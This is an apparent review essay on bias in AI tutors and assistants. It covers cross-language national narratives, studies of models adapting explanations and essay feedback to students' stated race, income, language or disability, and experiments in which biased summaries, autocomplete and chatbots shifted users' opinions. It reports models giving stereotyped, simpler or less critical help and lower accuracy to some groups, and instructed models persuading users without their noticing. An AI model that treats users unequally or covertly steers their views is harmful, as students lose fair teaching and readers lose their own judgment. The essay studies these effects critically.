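The wording of the statements is a bigger problem. One says that Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable". A model that would describe them as real but debatable has to answer no, and might answer yes in a language where the translated word is weaker. The instructions also ruled out "it depends", which would often be a tutor's best answer. The study shows that models can take different sides in different languages when they have to choose, but it doesn't measure how often they would in an ordinary explanation.

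### Choosing between national narratives

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested which side models prefer when given both. For each of 109 events involving the United States, Britain, China or the Soviet Union, they prepared a neutral description and statements of two countries' views. Four models then chose one view as correct, or called both equally correct or both misleading.

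GPT-4o-mini chose the American view over the Chinese one 81% of the time. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose the American view over the Chinese one 71% of the time and over the Soviet one 64% of the time. A model's country of origin therefore does not reliably predict which country's view it will choose. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick often called both views equally correct instead of choosing one.

The competing statements were not always equally persuasive. On the Greek Civil War of 1946–1949, the American statement names the Truman Doctrine, the policy under which the United States supported the Greek government. The Soviet statement contains only a complaint about "certain Western powers". A model might choose the American statement because it is more specific. Language models also drafted some of the statements, which the researchers then revised, so bias in the drafts could have affected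 the results. The researchers also did not establish which view the evidence supports in each case, so choosing the American view is not always a sign of bias.

Salnikov and colleagues report that translating the prompts into Russian, French and Chinese made little difference. Some of their figures change noticeably, but they are based on few events, and the models' choices don't consistently shift towards the view of the country whose language the prompt used. With Chinese prompts, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view over the Chinese one for 8 of 14 events, down from 11, while the Chinese model Qwen2.5 chose it for 7, up from 4.

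*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the prompt's language had little effect on how models scored the histories of five countries. The models often wrote out their reasoning in English even when the prompt was in another language, which may have reduced the effect.

These results may differ from those of Guey and colleagues because the tasks were different. Salnikov's test supplied both accounts in the prompt, whereas the response to an open question also depends on which accounts the model includes. In the inventions study, language had a larger effect on open questions than on the full set, which supports this explanation. If this explanation is right, a tutor's account should depend less on language when its course material contains the competing views.

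### Is there a neutral baseline?

A tutor's account of a war could be checked against one written by people whose country didn't take part. In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) compared how 20 language editions of Wikipedia describe 2,542 battles from 158 wars since 1900. They translated the articles into English and used software to identify who did what to whom in each sentence. The software then scored the people and countries involved using a list of verbs. In "Jack trapped Alice", for instance, Jack scores higher than Alice for power and for agency (acting on purpose).

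The Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions portrayed their own side as having more power and agency than the enemy. The Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions did the opposite, often describing resistance against a stronger opponent. This can also favour the home side, because readers tend to sympathise with the weaker party.

Much of the difference reflects who won. The share of battles that a language's side won correlated at 0.95 with the power gap between that side and its enemies. An army that wins more battles will be the subject of "defeated" more often, even in a fair account. But differences between the editions remained after Xia and Gomez-Zara accounted for battle results.

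When editions described wars that their own communities had no part in, their accounts were much alike, scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical. A school could therefore compare a tutor's account of the Korean War with the Finnish or Czech article. However, the main results don't include a comparable score for editions from countries that fought, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from having no stake in the war. Editors in uninvolved countries may also rely on the same English-language sources. Because the method scores verbs, it can also fail to detect when an account leaves out a massacre.

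Outsiders' accounts can also take sides, as they do with the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Wallachia (now part of Romania) and Hungary. Creanga and colleagues classified 119 citations in three language editions by which side's account they supported. In the Romanian edition, 91% supported the Romanian account. The English edition also favored the Romanian account, with 32% of citations supporting it and none supporting the Hungarian one. The Hungarian edition was the most balanced, with 23% supporting the Romanian account and 25% the Hungarian one.

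Only 2 of the 119 citations appeared in more than one edition. This is partly because editors cite books they can read. The researchers also didn't check how much overlap is normal for an uncontested event. Still, a model trained on these articles learns about the battle from almost entirely different historians in each language.

A Wikipedia baseline can also shift over time. Creanga and colleagues had a language model score articles on Bessarabia from 0 to 100 by how far they favoured the Romanian view. The Russian article's score stayed between 30 and 65 for years, then rose to 72 in 2024. An unchanged tutor that matched the old article would have seemed pro-Soviet compared with the new one.

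Creanga and colleagues therefore call a summary neutral if it describes the disagreement accurately and identifies who holds each view, instead of looking for a neutral edition. They tested this on Romanian and Turkish accounts of Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman camp in 1462. When they only asked a model to summarise the sources, it tended to settle the dispute in favour of one side, and a judge model gave the summary 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. When they told the model to keep the disagreement and attribute each claim, the score was 1.00. The perfect score is unsurprising, since the instruction matched the judge's criteria almost exactly.

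Attribution works well for interpretations, such as whether the attack was a success, but less well for facts that evidence can settle. If one source gives 15,000 deaths and another 1,500, a tutor should report both numbers and say which has better support. The most practical baseline for a history lesson is therefore a list of well-supported facts that any fair account should include, plus the main interpretations and who holds them. Someone still has to draw up that list, and deciding which questions to teach as open is a separate problem.

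### When one side of an argument becomes the default

The same devices work in arguments about values, where they can be harder to notice because there may be no missing fact to point to. Suppose a student has to write an essay on whether an eldest child should turn down a job abroad to care for ageing parents. A tutor might suggest this plan:

> Start with the idea that everyone has the right to choose their own path. Then look at the pressure some traditional families put on the eldest child. End with ways to set healthy boundaries while staying in touch.

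Every part of the plan is written as if individual choice matters more than duty to family, though this is never stated. The right to choose comes first and is presented as needing no defence, while duty appears only as "pressure" from "some traditional families". Even the compromise is based on the assumption that the child will go. The plan leaves out the parents' need for care, which is the main reason to stay.

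Reversing the sides makes the tilt easier to see:

> Start with the idea that children owe care to the parents who raised them. Then discuss the temptation some ambitious young people feel to put themselves first. End with ways to build a good career close to home.

Many readers who found the first plan reasonable will object to this one, although it has the same structure. Each plan treats one side as the default, so only the other side needs justification.

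Models seem to default to individual choice on some subjects. Jeripity Venkata's audit of advice included a dilemma much like this one, about an eldest child with a career opportunity in another country. A judge model scored how strongly each answer in the audit emphasised personal autonomy, and the average was about 4.6 out of 5. Compared with survey answers from each country, the advice leaned furthest towards the individual on a woman's career after marriage (by 1.85 points) and on arranged marriage (by 1.78).

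However, the models were 0.26 points more deferential than the survey answers on whether to challenge a manager. A school that tested its tutor only on workplace questions could conclude that the tutor leans towards deference and miss the opposite tilt in essays about marriage.

The size of these gaps is doubtful. The audit lists India's survey score on women's careers as 2.08 in one place and 1.00 in another. The audit also tested personal advice, and a model's answers might be more balanced when it helps with an essay.

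The wording of a question can favour one side before the model answers. Every dilemma in the audit ends with "What should I do?", which treats the decision as one person's to make, though in many families parents and siblings would expect to decide together. An essay title about what "an eldest child" should do has the same effect.

A more balanced plan would give reasons for both sides. The case for staying could include gratitude, the parents' need and the argument that a paid carer cannot replace a son or daughter. The case for going could include the child's own life, the money they could send home and the unfairness of giving one sibling a duty they all share. The tutor could then ask whether the answer changes if a brother lives next door, which would make the student work out where the duty comes from.

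## How explanations and feedback change with who the student is said to be

Suppose two students ask a tutor for comments on identical drafts of the essay about the eldest child. The tutor tells one to answer a counterargument, and the other to correct the spelling and write more about family. A model's replies vary by chance, but if this difference keeps recurring, the comments must depend on information the tutor has or has inferred about the students.

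### How a tutor learns who the student is

School records are the most direct source. Tan, Phalen and Demszky point out in *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) that a feedback tool connected to a learning management system, which many schools use to handle assignments and marks, may receive students' demographic details, past achievement and learning needs. A teacher can also type in a description, and a tutor with a memory feature can keep what a student mentioned weeks ago. Even without these, a name, a dialect or the content of an essay may hint at the student's background.

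Details about a student can affect an AI tutor's reply even when they have nothing to do with the task. The model computes each word from everything in the prompt, and it has no separate place to keep facts it shouldn't use. If a profile says the student is learning English, the model may therefore comment on grammar even when the essay's main weakness is its argument.

Some hints about a user's identity are much stronger than others. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) had three models guess the race of American users who asked for advice on health, pay or the law. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race. With only a name typical of Black Americans, it did so 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. The figure was about 10% for African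 American dialect and under 2% for a record of earlier chats.

A hint can also change a model's answers even when the model doesn't identify the group. OLMo-2, a small open model, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than that of the other models. Deleting race from a student's profile therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Test results also depend on the type of hint used. In eight of nine combinations of model and subject, two types of hint led to opposite conclusions about which race got higher salary figures or more "yes" answers.

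### One lesson for many students

In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested for this by telling models to teach a student with one stated characteristic, such as "low-income" or "Hispanic", and then changing only that characteristic. In one task, the model chose from ready-made explanations at several levels of difficulty, and in the other it wrote its own.

Some of the written explanations contained obvious stereotypes. When GPT-4o explained exchange rates, it had a low-income student swap apples for a friend's oranges, but suggested that a high-income student might be involved in international business. It also suggested that a Hispanic student might have a personal connection to border security. All three main models often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, although the prompt was in English.

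Difficulty didn't always follow the stereotype. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones, but wrote simpler explanations for the disabled students. Weissburg and colleagues count both as bias, since a text can be too hard for a student as well as too easy.

They summarise these differences with two scores. For a category such as income, mean absolute bias is the groups' average distance from the category's mean, and maximum difference bias is the distance between the highest and lowest groups. Their formula first divides by the spread between the groups, so the scores don't reflect the size of the gap. Three income groups that average 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 get the same bias scores as three that average 8, 10 and 12. The original averages are therefore a better guide to how much students' lessons differ.

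### Student profiles in India and the United States

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, extended the method from single characteristics to whole profiles. They wrote profiles of 100 Indian and 100 American college students. Every profile included the student's gender, income, disability status, location and type of college. The Indian profiles also included caste, school board and language of schooling, and the American ones included race and type of school. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

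In the ranking task, the model saw five maths problems with solutions, from level 1 (easiest) to level 5, and picked the best one for the student. The average of its picks is the mean choice value. In the writing task, the model explained a set problem, and the researchers calculated the mean grade level of its explanations. This is the average of three readability formulas, which estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs. The best known is the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

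grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Take this explanation of compound interest:

> Each year the bank adds money to your savings. The sum it adds also grows because your savings have grown.

The explanation has 20 words, 2 sentences and 25 syllables, so its grade level is 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.25 − 15.59, or about 3.1. Joining the sentences with "and" makes one sentence of 21 words and 26 syllables, which raises the grade level to 7.2 without changing the content.

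Gupta and colleagues report a gap of 2.55 grade levels between the most and least privileged profiles. Single characteristics made much less difference. On problems from India's engineering entrance exam, the grade level of GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. For American students, the averages were 11.23 and 10.62. Income had a statistically significant effect in all four models, and no other characteristic produced as many significant differences. Caste and race mostly had no significant effect.

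Three of the four models also wrote simpler explanations for Indian students from schools that taught in Hindi or a regional language than for those from English-medium schools. The gaps were between 0.14 and 0.26 standard deviations. That is probably around half a grade level or less, since GPT-4o-mini's income gap in India was 0.21 standard deviations, or 0.43 grade levels.

Gupta and colleagues also report a much larger language gap, about 2.6 grade levels, among students at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), India's most prestigious engineering colleges. This gap is hard to reconcile with the average effects and may come from comparing the most extreme profiles.

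They argue that disadvantages compound, so that the combined gap is larger than the sum of the separate ones. Part of their evidence is that the variance of the grade levels rose from 3.8 to 5.3 as they added characteristics to the profiles. But variance would also rise if each characteristic added its own separate effect, so this result doesn't show that the disadvantages compound.

### Is a simpler explanation a worse one?

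The prompt specified an explanation "suitable for this student's background and learning level" but gave no information about what the student knew, so following it fully meant using the profile. The study shows what models assume about students when told to adapt to their background. Those assumptions are a real risk for a school whose software sends student records to an AI tutor and tells it to personalise. The study is weaker evidence about a tutor that has the same records but no such instruction.

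Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler explanations, written at a lower grade level, may help students who are less fluent in English, but they object that the models infer fluency from the profile instead of from anything the student has written.

Two sample explanations show that a readability score reveals little about teaching. Qwen explained the same physics problem, about a lamp and a capacitor connected to an alternating current, to two students. Its explanation for a high-income IIT student from a big city scored 18.7. The one for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area scored 8.4, largely because it began by explaining what a capacitor does and what a phase angle is. Many students would find this introduction useful, but it used so much of the 512-token limit that the explanation never reached the advanced steps.

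Both explanations also contain the same mistake, which the readability formulas cannot detect. Each explanation subtracts the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. In an alternating-current circuit, the lamp and capacitor voltages peak at different times, so they don't simply add up to the supply voltage, and the correct figure is about 173 volts.

Other results in the study are harder to excuse. Income also affected the ranking task, and simplifying the English can't explain that difference because the model chose a level of mathematics. At the IITs, low- and middle-income students from disadvantaged castes got explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler than those for high-income students from privileged castes. Admission to an IIT is good evidence that a student can handle difficult mathematics, whatever their family earns.

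How a student is described can also affect whether the answer is right. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,000 multiple-choice science questions. Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of the questions correctly with no biography, 91.7% for an American with little education and 69.3% for an Iranian with little education. GPT-4 scored between 95% and 97% in all three cases.

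The exact wording of the biography also affected accuracy. Claude scored about 80% when given other biographies of Iranians with little education. Llama 3 dropped from 89% to 67% even when the biography described a highly educated American, so an irrelevant biography may lower accuracy whoever it describes. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected.

In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five models tutor a simulated student in maths, physics and chemistry, and changed only what the tutor's prompt said about the student. A judge model then checked whether the tutor found the student's mistake, held back the answer, broke the problem into steps, suggested a usable next step and corrected errors in a suitable tone.

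The measure of the gap between two groups runs from 0 (neither group does better overall) to 1 (the same group always does better when there is a difference). The largest average gap was 0.28, between native English speakers and other students, for DeepSeek-R1-70B in physics. A model trained specifically for tutoring had a larger language gap in all three subjects than the general model it was based on. In maths, the gap was 0.14 for the tutoring model and 0.07 for the general one.

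These averages show that the teaching changed but not which group did worse, because they leave out the direction of each gap. Chance alone would therefore produce an average above 0, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

### Feedback on identical essays

Essay feedback is a better test of whether labels distort teaching, because the essay itself shows what the student can do. Tan and colleagues took 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a rock formation on Mars that looks like a face. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models for comments that would "best address the student's needs". They sent each essay several times, either with no description of the student or with one added sentence, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino."

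To find out what changed, they compared how often each word appeared in the two sets of feedback. Suppose "evidence" makes up 200 of 10,000 words in the feedback for students labelled White and 100 of 10,000 in the feedback for students labelled Hispanic. The odds of the word are then 200/9,800 and 100/9,900, a ratio of about 2.02. The natural logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds ratio, is 0.70. A value of 0 would mean the word was equally common in both sets.

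A ratio based on a few occurrences could easily be due to chance, so the method divides the log-odds ratio by its standard error, which is roughly the square root of 1/200 + 1/100, or 0.12. This gives a z-score of 5.7. If the counts were 4 and 2, the ratio would be almost the same, but the z-score would be only 0.8. Tan and colleagues kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. They also adjusted the counts using each word's overall frequency, which makes extreme results for rare words less likely.

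The table gives some of the most distinctive words. It compares each racial label with "White", "female" with "male", and "English language learner" with no label.

| Label | More common in the feedback | Less common in the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | spelling, vocabulary, verb, tense | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument |
| Hispanic | family, cultural, English, polished | evidence, claim, reasoning, counterargument |
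| Black | great, excellent, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Asian | respect, culture, academic, polished | evidence, claim, vague, confusing |
| Female | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | specific, example, data, claim |

Students described as Black got more praise and less criticism, while students described as White were more often told that a claim was unclear or needed evidence. Tan and colleagues note that human teachers can do the same. In earlier research, teachers overpraised minority students' work and avoided seriously criticizing it, partly for fear of seeming racist. A student told only that a story is "powerful" doesn't learn about gaps in the argument.

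Other comments relied on stereotypes, much as the adapted maths problems did. GPT-4o suggested that a Hispanic student add a sentence about having "other important things to do, like family responsibilities", which would change the content of the essay. An Asian student was told in another comment to capitalise "I" to show self-respect.

Tan and colleagues then measured what share of the feedback consisted of each label's 20 most distinctive words, leaving out common words and words tied to the essay topics. Labelling a student an English language learner raised that share from 4.9% to about 8.7%. For the label "Black", the share rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. Some increase was certain, because the researchers had picked the words for being more common in the same feedback, but its size is still informative. The label "White" also slightly raised the share of words associated with "Black", so any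 mention of race seems to prompt some comments about identity.

When the prompt gave only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Names associated with Black Americans raised the share of words linked to the label "Black", but many other results were noisy. This fits Tonneau and colleagues' finding that models often fail to guess race from a name.

Effects that are weak on average can still matter in a particular tool. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a Common Sense Media test in which AI assistants for teachers recommended more punitive behavior plans for students with names associated with Black Americans.

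Tan and colleagues' evidence of lowered expectations is more convincing than Gupta and colleagues'. The essay had the same spelling mistakes whatever the label, so the label gave the models no good reason to find more of them or to stop asking for evidence. But Tan and colleagues counted words, and neither asked teachers to rate the feedback nor checked whether students' revisions improved. Sparks (2026) notes in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* that the study also didn't include the newest models.

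### Knowing the student without expecting less

A tutor needs information about a student to choose a good example. Kathmandu's units of land, for instance, help explain quarters only if the student knows them. But a tutor told that a student comes from a low-income family in a hill village may also choose easier mathematics. Withholding all information doesn't solve the problem, because the tutor then uses its default examples, such as summer jobs and moving to college.

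A tutor can avoid this problem by choosing examples and difficulty separately. A student's background is reasonable evidence of which examples will be familiar, but poor evidence of what the student can do, which a tutor can learn from a practice problem or a draft.

Asking the student is usually the most accurate way to choose examples. A tutor could offer problems about land, cricket and cooking and let the student pick one. This works for a student whose family has just moved to Kathmandu from the Terai, and it doesn't require the student to state an ethnicity or religion. The choice can still reveal something about the student's background, and a student may pick a topic they like over one that explains the idea well.

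Models also rarely ask without being told to. In *SIT-Eval* (2026), tutors followed a rule to clarify ambiguous messages only 11% of the time on average and usually guessed instead. The test covered ambiguity in general, so a tutor might do better with a simple instruction to ask about examples at the start.

The class's location takes less effort to provide, because a school can enter it once for everyone. It tells the tutor which currency, climate and school system to use. Since every student in the class gets the same description, it can't by itself make the tutor treat them differently, but it will be wrong for some of them, such as the student from the Terai. The description also has to be specific. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, Qwen's explanations were 0.32 standard deviations simpler for rural Indian students than for urban ones. "Uses Nepalese rupees and measures land in ropani"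 is more useful to a tutor than "rural", and less likely to make it simplify its explanations.

Identity labels are the least useful of the three for choosing examples and carry the most risk. "Hispanic" covers both a student who arrived from Honduras last month and one whose grandparents were born in Texas, and a tutor can't tell from the label what either of them does at weekends. Identity is sometimes relevant to the lesson, such as when a student wants to write about their own religion, but then the student can bring it up.

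Labels for learning needs are harder to leave out, since a student with a disability may need the tutor to work differently. But a school can describe the need instead of the category, for example with "read each question aloud" or "keep instructions short." The label "has a learning disability" doesn't specify what the tutor should change, and in Tan and colleagues' study it led to simpler feedback with less about reasoning.

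Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas whom Sparks interviewed, takes a similar approach with the writing coach she built. She leaves out students' backgrounds and gives it her marking criteria and a goal based on the student's current writing, such as helping a student who usually writes one to three sentences to write four or five.

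## What one-sided AI text does to people's opinions and writing

In experiments, adults who read one-sided AI text, or wrote with its help, moved towards its position on average. The shift ranged from barely detectable to substantial.

### History summaries and political opinions

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a model's default slant in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They gave 1,912 American adults short accounts of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was the Third World Liberation Front's 1968 campaign, in which student groups called for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. The campaign led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

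Each participant read about both events in one of four randomly assigned versions, one from Wikipedia and three from GPT-4o. For the default GPT-4o version, the researchers told the model only that it was a historian and teacher. For the other two, they first gave it liberal or conservative answers to survey questions. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

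| Summary | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. Here the standard deviation was about 0.7 points, so a difference of 0.10 gives a d of 0.14. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average reader of the default summary was more liberal than about 56% of Wikipedia readers, where 50% would mean no difference. A change of that size would be too small to notice in one student.

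Even this small effect is uncertain. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summary had no statistically significant effect on any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each one. If all three groups were unaffected, there would be no overall effect.

The evidence that deliberate slant changes opinions is stronger. The liberal summaries shifted opinions in all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on readers who were already conservative, perhaps because GPT-4o writes less convincingly when told to write against its usual lean.

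Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline, so the result doesn't show that the default summaries made readers' opinions more liberal than a neutral account would have. GPT-4o's default summaries of similar events, such as anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, also tended to have a liberal framing, but the researchers didn't test those summaries on readers.

### Slanted summaries can still teach facts

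People can also learn facts well from a slanted summary. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how much readers remembered, apparently in the same experiment. Readers of the default AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly than Wikipedia readers (d = 0.48), which puts their average score above those of about 68% of Wikipedia readers. Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries also scored higher than Wikipedia readers, and telling people that a summary was AI-generated made no significant difference.

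An earlier experiment with 193 people compared a ChatGPT summary of the strike with a blog post by experts and found the same effect size (d = 0.48). That comparison favoured the AI, because the researchers gave ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to cover them. In the larger experiment, they chose questions that readers could answer from any version. The AI summaries had shorter sentences and better readability scores, which may explain the advantage. Both experiments tested memory straight after reading, so the gain might not last until an exam.

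These results suggest that test scores are a poor way to detect slant. A quiz on the strike tests whether students know how many workers took part, not whether they think the workers were right to strike. A student could get full marks after reading a slanted summary, and a school could reasonably conclude that the tutor works well without noticing the slant.

### Suggestions that finish the writer's sentence

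Students also write with AI, and a suggested sentence may influence them more than reading the same argument would. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) studied this in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote short essays while a deliberately biased model suggested how to continue. For example, when a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view," the model completed the sentence by saying it should be, because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

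*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read a list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote unaided. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

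About 30% of the people who received suggestions never accepted one, yet their opinions also shifted. The shift is unlikely to be explained by who refused the suggestions, since people who reject arguments for testing are probably more likely to oppose it.

Psychologists have several explanations for why writing changes opinions. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, or infer their views from it. Alternatively, the arguments the AI suggested may come to mind most easily afterwards. Only the last explanation easily accounts for changed opinions among people who accepted none of the suggestions, but the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between them.

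In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions on subjects such as fracking and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, weeks before writing about them. Those who received biased suggestions from GPT-4 as they wrote moved away from their earlier answers and towards the position the suggestions supported, while those who wrote unaided didn't. Most participants were unaware of the influence, and about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Neither warning some participants about the bias before they wrote nor explaining it to others afterwards reduced the shift.

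These experiments probably exaggerate what a tutor's unplanned tilt would do. For an earlier study of the same kind, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. During preparation, they found that GPT-3's suggestions began to support writers who argued strongly against the view it was assigned, so they kept it biased by inserting a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary tutor has no such instruction, so a student who begins with a firm view may get suggestions that support it.

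### Conversations with a biased model

A tutor mostly answers questions, so conversation resembles tutoring more closely than autocomplete does. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to GPT-3.5. A hidden instruction made the model liberal, conservative or neutral.

In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

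The other task concerned obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end by divorce. The biased models moved opinions significantly further toward their bias than the neutral model did in five of eight comparisons. The effect may have been limited in some of the other three because people already agreed with the biased model or because the neutral model had moved them the same way. The results held for participants who, like many students at the start of a lesson, knew nothing about the subject beforehand.

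The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations. The conservative model's text focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal model's on a fairer society and vulnerable residents. This is framing by selection, as in the two summaries of Bessarabia, and it changed people's decisions without more forceful language.

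About two-thirds of the people who talked to a biased model recognised its bias. Recognising the bias did not significantly reduce its effect, although the study was too small to rule out a modest reduction. People who said they knew more about AI than most were slightly less affected in a few comparisons.

### Why some warnings work

Warnings can sometimes reduce persuasion. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer for a citizen. GPT-4.1 then tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation.

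Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A general notice that AI systems may be biased made no detectable difference. With a notice that the model's training text was skewed against the participant's own party, agreement fell by 0.93 points, a 23% reduction in persuasion. A stronger version, which also linked the head of OpenAI to the opposing party and showed a photograph of him with one of its politicians, reduced persuasion by 28%. People who saw this version also wrote more and argued more with the model.

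The warnings in the autocomplete study may have failed because they were too general. Science News compares them to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes a warning about misinformation, but also quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying the team told people the AI would be biased. A warning that doesn't specify the direction of the bias gives readers little idea which arguments to doubt. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice also failed, which supports this explanation.

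The difference between the tasks may also matter. People can argue with a chatbot, and those who saw the strongest warning did so more. An autocomplete suggestion appears within the writer's sentence, and the task doesn't involve arguing with it. Giving autocomplete users a warning that names a political side would help separate the two explanations.

A warning that names a side can also make people reject good information. GPT-4.1's arguments supported the economists' view, so the warned participants were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. If a school told students in Cairo that their tutor was trained mostly on American text, they might rightly question its account of the Suez Crisis but also doubt its answers about vaccines. None of these experiments tested a warning about national culture. Since even the strongest political warning left almost three-quarters of the persuasive effect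 intact, a school shouldn't expect a warning to make up for a tutor's bias.

### American suggestions and Indian writers

AI suggestions can change how people write about their own culture, even when nobody has told the model to take a side. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

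The first food the model suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most people ignored these suggestions and typed what they had in mind. Three of the 36 Indian participants who received suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 who wrote unaided, but the numbers are too small to show that the model changed their choices.

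The suggestions more clearly influenced how participants described Indian subjects. One person who wrote about Diwali unaided mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with suggestions described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and referred to "traditional Indian breakfast items", as if explaining India to a foreigner. An unaided essay on biryani described the Malabar style, made with nutmeg and served with date chutney, while one written with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices".

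Indian participants accepted an average of 25% of the suggestions in each task, and American participants accepted 19%. Model-written text made up about 53% of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans'. Both groups finished about a third faster with suggestions, but Indians had to edit the suggestions in slightly more of the tasks.

To compare whole essays, Agarwal and colleagues converted each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text's content and style. They measured the similarity of two essays as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same subject rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them.

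Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, find that with some embedding models, this measure rises when texts get longer, even if their content stays the same. Length probably doesn't explain the increase here, because essays in all four groups were of similar length.

A more serious problem is that any shared source of phrases makes essays more alike, whether or not the phrases are American. The Americans' essays also became more similar to one another. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared essays written with suggestions to unaided essays from the other country. Suggestions moved Indian essays towards unaided American ones (d = 0.22) more than they moved American essays towards unaided Indian ones (d = 0.12). This suggests a shift towards American styles, but both effects are small. The calculation also treats every pair of essays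 as separate evidence, although each essay appears in many pairs, so the result is less certain than it looks.

The researchers also trained a simple program to guess from a text's embedding whether its writer was Indian or American. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unaided essays to 83.5% on those written with suggestions. For the emails, which rarely needed to mention food or festivals, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, so the suggestions removed most of the difference that the program could detect in the emails. However, only 65 emails were written with suggestions, so the exact figure could easily change in a larger study.

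The closest study to a replication suggests that the influence isn't specific to American styles. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write to a supervisor in their own language. Each person wrote one email unaided, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect AI draft full of apologies and polite phrases. Unaided, the Japanese participants used more apologies and polite requests than the Americans. With a draft, both groups shifted towards the draft's style. Japanese participants shifted most with the direct draft, and Americans with the indirect one.

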